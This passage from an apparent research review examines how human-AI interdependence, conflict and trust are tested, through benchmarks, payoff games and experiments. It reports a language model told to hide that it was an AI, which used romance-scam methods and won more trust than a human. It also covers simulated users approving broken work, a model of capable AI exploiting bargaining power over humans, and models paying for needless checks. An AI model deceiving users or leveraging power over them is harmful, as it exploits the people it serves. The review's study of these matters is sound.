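The differences between groups of people are harder to attribute to the choice of tasks, because every group drew on the same 18 tasks. The agent completed 50.6 per cent of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent respectively, although the second group had only 22 participants. A single simulated customer cannot represent both groups. The differences between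 countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure.

| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

When the customers were people, most failures came from the customer's side, for example from a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. An agent that depends on a person has to catch such problems, and simulated customers give it less practice at doing so. Assigning blame is partly a judgement, however, because a better agent might have prevented some of these errors by asking another question.

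*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compared 31 simulators with 451 people across 165 τ-bench tasks. It found that simulated customers are too cooperative and too alike. They tend to give all their information at once and, when the agent makes a mistake, to change course without objecting. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above those with people.

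Their index of similarity to people runs from 0 to 100. It averages four measures of behaviour, one of task success and one of users' ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not consistently better at imitating customers.

In both studies, the human participants played customers from written instructions, so they had less at stake than someone with a real order to return. They also only had to supply information, not operate a phone under the agent's guidance, so neither study shows how far the telecom scores would fall with real customers.

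### When the simulated user removes the dependence

A simulated user can also fail to follow the benchmark's instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the user. Average success ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent across seven simulators.

The most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated telecom customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent asked for either. The instructions required customers to wait to be asked, because asking is part of the agent's task. When a customer volunteers everything, the agent depends less on asking good questions.

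This hardly affects the success rate. Early disclosure lowered the rate by only 4.3 points on average, and more often than not the rate was slightly higher with it. But in successful conversations with early disclosure, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. The agent had the same success rate, 94.7 per cent, with two telecom simulators, although one simulator followed all its instructions in 73.7 per cent of conversations and the other in 47.4 per cent.

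In nearly 40 per cent of all telecom conversations, the agent succeeded and the customer broke at least one instruction. A telecom score near 100 per cent is therefore only weak evidence that an agent can get information from a customer who doesn't volunteer it. Some of the violations may be harmless, and the same language model wrote and applied the criteria for judging them. That model also missed some serious faults, since a separate check found 54 conversations in which the customer failed to take a required action on the phone, and 23 of these had passed every criterion.

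Better measures of simulators may help, but they need testing too. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal or favouring one agent over another, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty users lower scores. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults. A fourth, adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none, but it was designed for customer service, and the test used projects such as building web apps and games.

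Some of the combined scores even rose when the simulated user had been told to approve broken work. Like a customer who volunteers everything, such a user makes the agent's job easier, because the agent no longer has to satisfy anyone. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults, but the team had designed both the faults and the measures. When they applied these measures to six simulators using 351 real sessions, no simulator was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and staying faithful to each user.

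## Conflicting interests and unequal power

When partners share a score, a test can show only how well an agent helps. When their payoffs are separate, either partner can also exploit the other, give way, bargain or retaliate. The test then has to record what each partner received, because the total can be high even when one partner loses.

### How a total can rise while the person loses

In this invented example, a person and an AI agent fill separate orders in a kitchen with one oven, and each keeps the points from their own orders. In every round, each either shares the oven or tries to monopolise it. The agent works faster, so it gains more than the person would from having the oven to itself. The first number in each cell gives the person's points.

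| | Agent shares | Agent monopolises |
|---|---|---|
| **Person shares** | 50, 50 | 20, 100 |
| **Person monopolises** | 70, 20 | 10, 60 |

If the agent stops sharing and the person keeps sharing, the total rises from 100 to 120 while the person's portion falls from 50 to 20. A benchmark that reported only the total would show this as an improvement.

The next table compares three rules the agent could follow over ten rounds. All but the last column assume a person who always shares.

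| Agent's rule | Person, per round | Agent, per round | Total | Gap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Always monopolise | 20 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Share first, then copy the partner's last choice | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 2 |

Exploitability here means the most a partner can gain per round, above the 50 points from mutual sharing, by taking advantage of the agent's rule. Against the copying agent, a partner gains only by monopolising the oven in the last round, when the agent can no longer respond. This earns the partner 20 extra points, an average of 2 per round. The first and third rules produce the same behaviour with a cooperative partner, so telling them apart requires a selfish one.

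The total still matters. If the agent used the oven alone and gave the person 40 of its 100 points, both would end up with 60. An environment that allows such transfers can test whether an agent finds this bargain.

An agent can also be exploited if it is predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examines this with asymmetric matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player gets 4 points for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, while the second gets 1 for any mismatch. Only an even mix gives the second player nothing to exploit, even though the 4 points make heads tempting. If the first player chooses heads 80 per cent of the time, the second can always choose tails and win 80 per cent of rounds instead of half. The paper reports that language models' own payoffs influence their mix, as people's do.

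### Coins with human players

In the game of Coins, two players of different colours walk around a small room picking up coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) paid 501 people to play Coins with trained agents in three studies.

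In Coins, a player who takes the other player's coin instead of leaving it gains 1 point. This leaves the owner 3 points worse off, because the owner receives a 2-point penalty and misses the 1 point the coin would have earned them. If each player faces one such choice, dependence is 0.9, correspondence is −0.6 and joint control is zero. Coins therefore tests whether players refrain from taking each other's coins, and it requires little coordination.

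Two of the agents valued only their own reward, and two aimed to balance their own reward with their partner's. The researchers made one agent of each kind clumsy by replacing half of its moves. When trained with copies of themselves, the selfish agents never learned to leave each other's coins alone, and their combined score stayed around zero. The prosocial agents picked up fewer coins but earned more together.

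People preferred the prosocial agents. They also preferred the clumsier of the two selfish agents, presumably because it was worse at taking their coins. In the first study, people's impressions of an agent's warmth and competence explained 44 per cent of the variation in their preferences, while their own scores explained 36 per cent. Some people also took advantage of the prosocial agents. One participant "stole some of their coins because it was easy" and felt bad about it, though such remarks aren't evidence of how common this was.

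In the second and third studies, McKee and colleagues added 2 points to every reward so that nobody could lose points. If a coin's owner would otherwise collect it, taking it still leaves the taker 1 point better off and the owner 3 points worse off. But if nobody would otherwise collect it, taking a partner's coin lowers the pair's total by 1 in the original game and raises it by 3 in the new one. The same greedy agent could therefore look harmful in one version and helpful in the other when judged by the team total.

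### Repeated games with people and machines

An algorithm can also do well by coercing its partners. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in two-player games with two options each. In games of 50,000 rounds, an algorithm called Bully had the highest average payoff but ranked 20th on a measure of its worst results. The best all-round algorithm, S++, cooperated with similar partners and exploited weaker ones.

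S++ reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with each other either. Crandall and colleagues then let all players, including S++, exchange short messages before each round. In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and S++. According to a 2017 preprint of the study, many people stopped cooperating after establishing cooperation, which almost always lost them points, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. S++ rarely abandoned cooperation or broke a promise.

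The players in that study did not know whether their partner was a machine. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants, who in the main condition were told whether their partner was a person or a machine. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. The partners were people or language-model agents with one of three personas. Selfish agents maximised their own payoff, cooperative agents tried to help the person, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the joint one, with a slight preference for their own.

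People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents, and also about half a standard deviation less with cooperative ones. Many agreed to cooperate and then defected, more often with cooperative agents than with fair ones. A test that scored only the human's earnings would not measure the agent's resulting losses.

Fair agents sometimes broke promises too, and people cooperated most with agents that broke them occasionally. The three personas also differed in other ways, including what they wrote, so the broken promises may not explain the higher cooperation. The experiment also provides little evidence about retaliation, since a person who exploited an agent moved on to a new partner.

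Whether an agent's loss matters to people depends partly on who receives its points. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed more than 160 studies, which differed drastically in how they handled machine payoffs and what they told participants about them. It also reported an experiment with 1,198 people, who showed much more concern for a machine partner's payoff when they knew that a human would receive it. Participants therefore need to know whether exploiting an agent takes money from the person it represents or only points that nobody receives.

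### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot, the suite of multi-agent games that includes a version of Counter Circuit, separates the rules of a game from the other players in it, so the same agent can play with unfamiliar partners either as a "visitor" in the minority or a "resident" in the majority. The 2024 Concordia contest applied this design to language-model agents that talk and act in simulated stories. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes five settings.

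| Setting | Common interest | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Both merchants can gain from a deal | Each wants a better price |
| Labour action | Enough strikers can win higher wages for all | Each worker can earn wages by not striking |
| State formation | Two villages need an alliance against raiders | Each has its own people to satisfy |
| Pub coordination | Friends want to meet | They prefer different pubs |
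| Reality show | Contestants can cooperate in small games | Some games reward defection |

Each of the 25 teams designed an agent's memory and reasoning steps around the same small model, Gemma 2. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or coordination. Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

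The contest ranked agents by their own returns, on the reasoning that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. But Smith and colleagues also included some uncooperative partners and opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. An agent that profited from these would have ranked as more cooperative. Reporting the partners' returns as well would help distinguish such agents from those that found gains for both sides.

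Rankings also depended on the partners, none of which were human. When the six finalists played each other, the agent that had ranked first in the main evaluation finished last, and the agent that had ranked fourth won.

### Bargaining with language models

Some bargaining experiments test people and AI separately. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people traded chips in groups of three and received any increase in the value of their chips as a bonus. Language models and other programs then played from the same starting positions, but only among themselves. The study shows how each kind of player bargains with its own kind, but not who would gain if people and AI bargained with each other.

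People faced language models directly in GLEE, a collection of economic games that *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses to test how well models predict human choices. In one game, a seller profits from every sale regardless of the product's quality, and a buyer decides in each of 20 rounds whether to buy. The data include 3,180 decisions by human buyers. These decisions could also be used to measure harm, by comparing each person's earnings with what a buyer would earn by ignoring all the seller's messages. A person who earned less than that would have lost by listening to the seller.

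### The power to leave

In the oven example, the person and the agent have conflicting interests (correspondence is −0.77) and unequal power. Dependence is 0.99 for the person but 0.38 for the agent, so the agent's choice matters a great deal to the person, while the agent largely controls its own result.

These figures leave out what happens if either one leaves. Suppose the person could earn 40 points a round alone and the agent 45. If the agent monopolises the oven, the person can get at most 20 by staying, so they leave. The agent then earns 45 alone, less than the 50 it would have earned by sharing. The person's option to leave therefore gives even a selfish agent a reason to share.

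Now suppose the person gave up their own oven to join the kitchen and would earn only 10 if they left. They are better off staying for 20, even though that is half of what they earned before they met the agent. The person has lost their leverage without any change in the payoff table.

In McKee and colleagues' third study, 301 participants played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. They were more likely to stay with an agent they had rated as warm. However, the agents had finished training, so the prospect of losing a partner could not change how they played. Testing whether the option to leave gives people leverage would require an agent that can adjust its play in response to that option.

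Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a mathematical model on the difference between what people had before AI and what they would have if bargaining failed. Humans receive a share *x* of all resources and the AI receives the rest. The payoffs are:

Human payoff = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

AI payoff = (1 − α) × goal output + α × human payoff

Here *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands, and α is how much the AI cares about humans. The AI's goal output is proportional to its share of resources. If humans receive less than the share they need to keep working, this output falls to a fraction θ of its full level, so θ measures the AI's independence from humans. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, which gives a payoff of 0.63.

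If the AI does not care about humans, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when:

θ < 1 − the larger of the minimum share and 1/*s*

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands and the minimum share is 0.1. Humans then need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, and both sides can benefit as long as θ is below 0.75. Even then, they may agree on a deal that leaves humans worse off than before AI. If θ is 0.5 and failed bargaining would halve humans' earlier payoff, they would be left with a payoff of 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power can offer them the minimum share, which gives them 0.33. Humans do slightly better by accepting than by refusing, but their payoff is about half what it was before AI.

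The model's conclusion that such relationships become unstable depends on Mohseni's assumptions that a more capable AI needs humans less, has more bargaining power and can impose larger losses on humans if bargaining fails, while the losses humans can impose on it shrink relative to its output. The claim that AI would eventually need near-perfect alignment to keep humans as well off as before also assumes that its goals are insatiable. Most of the results treat all humans as one party and all AI systems as another. Mohseni accepts that humans would lose nothing from failed bargaining if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them.

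Experimenters could use the model to choose what to vary in a test, though it is not evidence about how existing agents behave. They could change what the person keeps if negotiations fail while holding the other payoffs constant, or vary whether the person is replaceable. In the model, if the AI can get the same input from several identical groups, each group receives only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the input.

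### How often interests conflict

Much teamwork involves largely common interests, so a benchmark without conflict might represent it well enough. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life* (Columbus, Molho and colleagues, 2020). Participants in the Netherlands received seven messages a day for a week and described their most recent situation with someone else, using a short form of the Situational Interdependence Scale.

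| | Couples | Individuals with any partner |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 278 | 284 |
| Situations reported | 6,766 | 7,248 |
| Conflict rated above the midpoint | 7.25% | 9.45% |
| Power rated as exactly equal | 78.25% | 69.4% |

According to these reports, conflicting interests and unequal power are uncommon. But people cooperated less when interests conflicted, and their own cooperation fell more sharply with conflict when they had more power. Power on its own had no clear relation to cooperation. A benchmark that varied only conflict or only power could miss how the two interact.

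People rated each situation after it happened, so a conflict that ended well may have seemed mild. Columbus and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have seen less conflict because they cared about the other person or expected to meet again. When both members of a couple described the same situation, their conflict ratings correlated at only 0.30. None of the situations was chosen to represent work with AI, and people may not have the same ties to a company's AI agent as to a partner or colleague.

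A laboratory part of the study suggests that people are especially alert to exploitation. Participants rated conflict at 3.20 out of 5 in Chicken and 2.25 in the Stag Hunt, a game where both players do best by cooperating but cooperation is risky if the other does not. The two games had the same correspondence of 0.20, so that measure alone would not reveal the difference. Columbus and colleagues attribute the difference to the chance of exploitation, which exists in Chicken but not in the Stag Hunt.

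Parties that share a goal can still have private interests. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) distinguish coordination from cooperation with the example of drivers, who need to agree on a side of the road but may still gain by breaking the rule to overtake. They add that AI providers have their own interests. For example, a provider that charges by usage may earn more when its agent takes more steps to reach the same result.

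Some agents also work where conflict is routine. Wang and colleagues mention Pactum, whose agents negotiate with vendors on behalf of Walmart. The daily average across couples and friends is a poor guide to how often a vendor's interests will conflict with Walmart's.

Rare conflicts deserve testing even for other agents, because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains. Suppose an agent earns a person 1 point in each of 92 harmonious interactions and loses them 12 points in each of 8 conflicts. The person ends up 4 points worse off, although the agent helped 92 per cent of the time. On a benchmark made up only of the harmonious cases, that agent would have a perfect record. Conflicts are not always more important than other situations. In a pilot study by Columbus and colleagues, people's ratings of a situation's importance were unrelated to conflict.

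## Testing trust between people and AI partners

Someone who relies on an AI agent takes a risk, because the agent may have different interests or make a mistake. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) gives the example of asking a language model for a literature review, which may cite papers that don't exist. The person could instead write the review themselves. A test of trust needs both the risk and the alternative, because someone who expects the agent to fail might still use it if failure would do no harm or if they had no other option.

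### Recognising a trust situation

*Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) defines trust as a belief that a partner (the trustee) will act in a way that reduces the risk a person (the trustor) has taken. This definition leads to five conditions, and an analyst can check the middle three against an outcome matrix.

The table applies them to two earlier examples. In the trust game, the first player either keeps 10 points or gives them to the second player, who receives 30 and returns half or nothing. In the kitchen task, two cooks earn 20 points only if both work.

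| Condition | Trust game | Kitchen task that needs both cooks |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee does not act before the trustor | Met | Met, as both choose at once |
| If the trustor relies on the trustee, the result depends on the trustee | Met: 15 or 0 | Met: 20 or 0 |
| If the trustor does not, the result does not depend on the trustee | Met: 10 either way | Met: 0 either way |
| Fulfilled trust is better than not trusting, which is better than broken trust | Met: 15 > 10 > 0 | Not met: broken trust costs nothing |
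| The trustor thinks it likely enough that the trustee will keep the trust | Met if the likelihood is above two-thirds | Irrelevant |

The two-thirds threshold comes from comparing 10 guaranteed points with a chance *p* of getting 15, which is worth more on average only when 15*p* exceeds 10.

A task can require two partners without testing trust. In the kitchen task's Forced Coordination layout, a cook who distrusts the other gains no points by withholding onions. Counter Circuit tests trust better because carrying onions alone is fairly safe, while passing them relies on the partner to use them. But because the two share a score, the cook can only doubt whether the partner will notice the onions and use them well. The cook would have more reason to doubt whether the partner wants to help if the two had separate payoffs.

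Wagner and Arkin tested their conditions on five situations from Kelley's atlas. Chicken and a situation called Trust passed. The prisoner's dilemma failed because defecting does not protect a player from the partner's choice. They call a situation "forced trust" when every option leaves the trustor exposed to that choice. They also describe the prisoner's dilemma as a borderline case that would pass with slightly different payoffs and cut-offs, but it would still fail their fourth condition because defecting against a cooperator always pays more than mutual cooperation. A player who defects in a single round may be quite sure that the partner will cooperate.

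The five examples checked the framework against intuition rather than people's judgements. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that their later experiments partly supported the framework and partly conflicted with it.

### Predicting when people will trust

Game theorists often predict trust by working backwards from what a selfish trustee would do. In the trust game, such a trustee would keep all 30 points, so the first player should keep the original 10. People trust more often than this predicts. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, tested whether measures from interdependence theory predict trust better.

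One of their measures is the trustee's actor control, which shows how much the trustee gains by its own choice to keep the trust. They call this the trustee's commitment. Another is a trust index adapted from Gottman's research on couples, which uses the trustor's payoffs:

Trust index = ½ + actor control / (2 × partner control)

In the trust game, handing over the points lowers the first player's payoff by 2.5 on average, and a trustworthy partner raises it by 7.5. The index is therefore ½ − 2.5/15, or one-third. Razin and Feigh interpret a value below one-half to mean that the trustor is inclined not to trust, so the trustee's incentives have to bring the trust about.

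Razin and Feigh's first study used data from a competition in which 116 students had played 240 two-person games. They kept the 106 games in which trusting could leave a player either better or worse off than not trusting, fitted their models to 47 of them and tested the models on the other 59. The selfish-trustee prediction alone explained 75.3 per cent of the variation in trust. The best models had lower errors and relied mainly on the trust index and the trustee's commitment, while measures of fairness and kindness added little. Self-interest explained 97.6 per cent of the variation in the trustees' choices, and the interdependence measures hardly improved on that.

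The contrast with game theory is smaller than it looks. In all these games, a player who did not trust received a fixed amount, so partner control equals joint control and the trust index is one minus the likelihood at which trusting becomes worthwhile. In the trust game, the two values are one-third and two-thirds, and ordinary game theory gives the same threshold. The study is good evidence that people weigh possible gains against possible losses, which the selfish-trustee prediction ignores, but weaker evidence that the theory's kinds of control add something new.

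The second study removed this restriction. A driver who refuses to use a self-driving car, for instance, may regret it if the car would have worked and feel satisfied if it would have failed. Razin and Feigh wrote 34 scenarios with payoff tables that could include such differences. Sixty people each read eight scenarios, half about machines and half about other people, and decided whether to trust.

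The selfish-trustee prediction now explained 55.6 per cent of the variation. Most game-theoretic methods did little better than chance on decisions that had not been used to fit them, and the interdependence models all did better. One of these models had matched every decision in the data used to fit it, but that is weak evidence of how well it would predict new ones. In a simpler model, the most important factor was the trustor's joint control, meaning how much the trustor gained by trusting a trustworthy partner and avoiding an untrustworthy one. The trustee's commitment came next, followed by the trust index, and these three factors alone gave an accuracy of 70 per cent.

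The models fitted decisions about people and machines roughly equally well, which Razin and Feigh take as a sign that the same account covers both. But the participants only read about the machines, and most said they had concentrated on the payoff table, which looks much the same whether the partner is a person or a machine.

### Stated trust, reliance and justified reliance

Stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance need separate measures. Stated trust is what a person reports about a partner, and reliance is whether they act on its advice or hand work to it. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when it was the better choice given what the person could know at the time. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), whether reliance is appropriate depends on the task and on how accurate the advice is. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) adds the available alternatives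 and people's confidence in their own judgement, and cites evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect reliance but not trust.

Stated trust can change without a matching change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that helps people compare a language model's claims with evidence from research papers. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. Some edited the model's answers very little because they were short of time. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a modest change.

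People can also report high trust in a partner that doesn't deserve it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants spent a week chatting with a person and a language model, both of which used romance scammers' methods. The model, which had instructions never to reveal that it was an AI, received markedly higher trust scores than the person. A benchmark that rewarded agents for high trust ratings would have rewarded the model for manipulating participants more effectively.

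People's opinions of an AI partner can also differ from team scores. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a rule-based program, SmartBot, and with an agent trained by the Other-Play method. People clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all the questions, although the scores did not differ significantly. A follow-up with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), found that the team's final score predicted preferences less well than some other measures, including the variety of the agent's actions and its ability to play with other AI agents. Neither preferences nor scores show whether a player was right to act on a particular hint.

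### How repeated rounds create a trust situation

The prisoner's dilemma does not meet the conditions for trust when people play it once, but it can when they play it repeatedly. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used payoffs of 30 for each player if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The table shows a player's expected total under two simple plans.

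| Player's plan | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

Now fulfilled trust (150) is better than either result of defecting (105 or 85), and both of those are better than broken trust (68). Defecting is safer, though its result still varies by 20 points, compared with 82 for cooperating. Cooperating gives a better average result if the player thinks the partner is more than about 27 per cent likely to cooperate until betrayed. The prospect of future rounds creates the trust situation, because a partner can respond later to what a player does now.

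The 234 participants played seven such games, either with GPT-5.2 or with another person. Without communication, they cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though this difference was barely significant and faded in the later games.

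Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish only about half the times their partner defected. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which best fitted the play of 40 per cent of participants. With the AI, that strategy best fitted nobody's play, and 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally.

This reliance on the AI was mostly justified, since GPT-5.2 usually opened with cooperation and rarely defected first. But this behavior also meant that the experiment could not cleanly separate unconditional cooperators from people who would stop after a betrayal, as Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge. Having the AI break a promise at a set round would distinguish the two groups.

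Language models may be poor substitutes for people in such a test. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the small open models tested either cooperated at a high rate in both settings or cooperated more when partners changed.

### Mistakes, choices and repair

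After a bad result, people may not know whether their partner made an error or had other priorities, which is a problem of information certainty. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the partner explains which it was. In a simulated military mission, 44 students followed a guide that could detect explosives. The guide first led them safely past one, but later there was an explosion a few metres ahead. The guide then explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the danger.

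Each student completed one mission with each explanation. They rated the guide from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
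| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error at least partly repaired all three ratings. Explaining a choice repaired only the ability rating and lowered the benevolence rating further. This reaction was sensible, because the students had learned that the guide put speed ahead of their safety. An explanation that fully restored their trust would have left them with a less accurate view of the guide. Evaluations of trust repair should therefore not always count a return to the original rating as success.

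The experiment measured only stated trust. The students were told to stay as close to the guide as possible, so they had no safer option and could not show distrust by leaving. Their answers about whether they would take the guide on another mission did not differ significantly between the two explanations. The results were also similar whether the guide appeared as a soldier or a robot, but both were virtual characters controlled by an experimenter.

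*Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) also found that violations of integrity mainly reduced moral trust in a robot, while failures of competence mainly reduced trust in its performance. Denying responsibility made people more uncomfortable than apologising or offering compensation.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and a colleague in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. After three mistakes, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. The lasting distrust may be reasonable, since a promise is less credible from a robot that has already failed three times.

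### Required and optional dependence after wrong advice

Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, varied how much people depended on RescueBot, a virtual agent whose advice was sometimes wrong. Eighty people, 20 in each of four groups, searched for disaster victims with RescueBot. In the independent group, either partner could do everything alone. In the complementary group, RescueBot removed obstacles and the person rescued victims. In the optional group, either could work alone, but working together was four times faster. In the required group, they had to do everything together.

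RescueBot also gave advice before three spells of heavy rain. Anyone caught outside lost 10 points, out of a maximum score of 36. The first and third times, RescueBot correctly advised people to take shelter. The second time, it wrongly told them to keep working, then apologised and explained its error. The table gives average stated trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, after each spell. The last column shows how many of the 20 people in each group followed each piece of advice, calculated from the published rates.

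| Group | Stated trust | People who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.91, 3.24, 3.69 | 13, 12, 16 |
| Complementary | 3.87, 3.31, 3.64 | 16, 15, 16 |
| Optional | 4.19, 3.13, 3.53 | 13, 15, 17 |
| Required | 4.14, 3.01, 3.73 | 16, 18, 19 |

Stated trust fell in every group after the wrong advice and then partly recovered. It stayed significantly below its starting level only in the optional and required groups. Trust ratings in these two groups also followed RescueBot's accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.69, compared with about 0.4 in the others. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint work probably makes people's trust more accurate.

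The ratings only weakly support this. The two groups that worked jointly started with higher trust, and the four groups did not differ significantly at any single point. RescueBot's accuracy was also 100 per cent, then 50, then 67 for everyone. A higher correlation therefore mainly shows that trust fell more sharply and then partly recovered, not that people could tell good advice from bad.

Reliance followed a different pattern. Across all four groups, 58 people followed the first piece of advice, 60 the second and 68 the third, so more people followed RescueBot after its mistake than before. This does not mean they trusted it more, because the third piece of advice was to take the safe option, and people who had just seen what the rain could do had good reason to take shelter whatever they thought of RescueBot's forecasts. Only the second piece of advice involved a substantial risk, and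 by then people had seen one correct forecast and no wrong ones. The study counts following that advice as inappropriate because it turned out to be wrong, but following it may have been justified when people made the choice.

The advice was also about the weather, while the groups differed in how they depended on RescueBot for rescue work. A more direct test would have RescueBot make its mistake during a joint rescue. In the optional group, the share of tasks that people then chose to do alone would show whether they relied on it less. In the required group, researchers could measure trust only by asking people about it, because they could not work alone.

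### Whether language models rely on partners sensibly

An AI agent also has to decide when to trust its partners, and its questionnaire answers may not predict what it does. *Social Priors* (2026) trained language models towards either prosocial or antisocial behaviour. One antisocial version reported less trust than the original model on a questionnaire, yet sent more money in a trust game when it knew nothing about the other player's past behaviour.

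Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested justified reliance directly. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate work to a partner, check it or take over. Because the rules give the costs and the probability that the partner will fail, the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost, after accounting for the value of anything the model would learn for later decisions.

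The best of the seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios, or 97 per cent. The other six did so in 56 to 82 per cent. Their mistakes often came from too much caution. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner was not worth the cost, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one example, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and every model except GPT-5.6 Sol paid for it.

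A model can respond to evidence about a partner and still misjudge how much to rely on it. In 36 further pairs of cases, Chu and Huang changed the partner's record or the rules behind it and checked whether the model's decision changed when it should. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its decision as expected in every pair, but both decisions were correct in only 86 per cent of them. In one pair, the best choice was the ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and a contract that rewarded performance after the partner failed. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after success and a costlier guarantee after failure. It was right to choose more protection after failure, but it paid for too much both times.

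All the partners in these scenarios followed stated probabilities. A model working with a person has to estimate how reliable that person is, and the person may change their behaviour if the model keeps checking their work.

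## Criteria for evaluations of interdependence

No single test covers every part of interdependence, so the eight criteria below combine solo runs, cross-play, separate payoffs and a test of trust. They are proposals based on the evidence so far, not an established standard. They apply to the evaluation rather than the agent, so an agent can still do badly in an evaluation that meets all eight.

| Requirement | Measurement | Result that fails it |
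|---|---|---|
| Solo and idle-partner runs | Best score with the partner absent, with the partner idle, and for two players trained to work separately | Two players who ignore each other match the best team |
| Dependence in both directions | Change in each partner's own output when the other stops | One partner's output stays the same |
| Private information that only the partner can supply | Score when the partner's signals come from a different game | The score does not fall |
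| Varied starts and partners | Score of a fixed list of actions copied from an earlier game, and scores with partners from several sources | The copied actions do as well as an agent that reacts |
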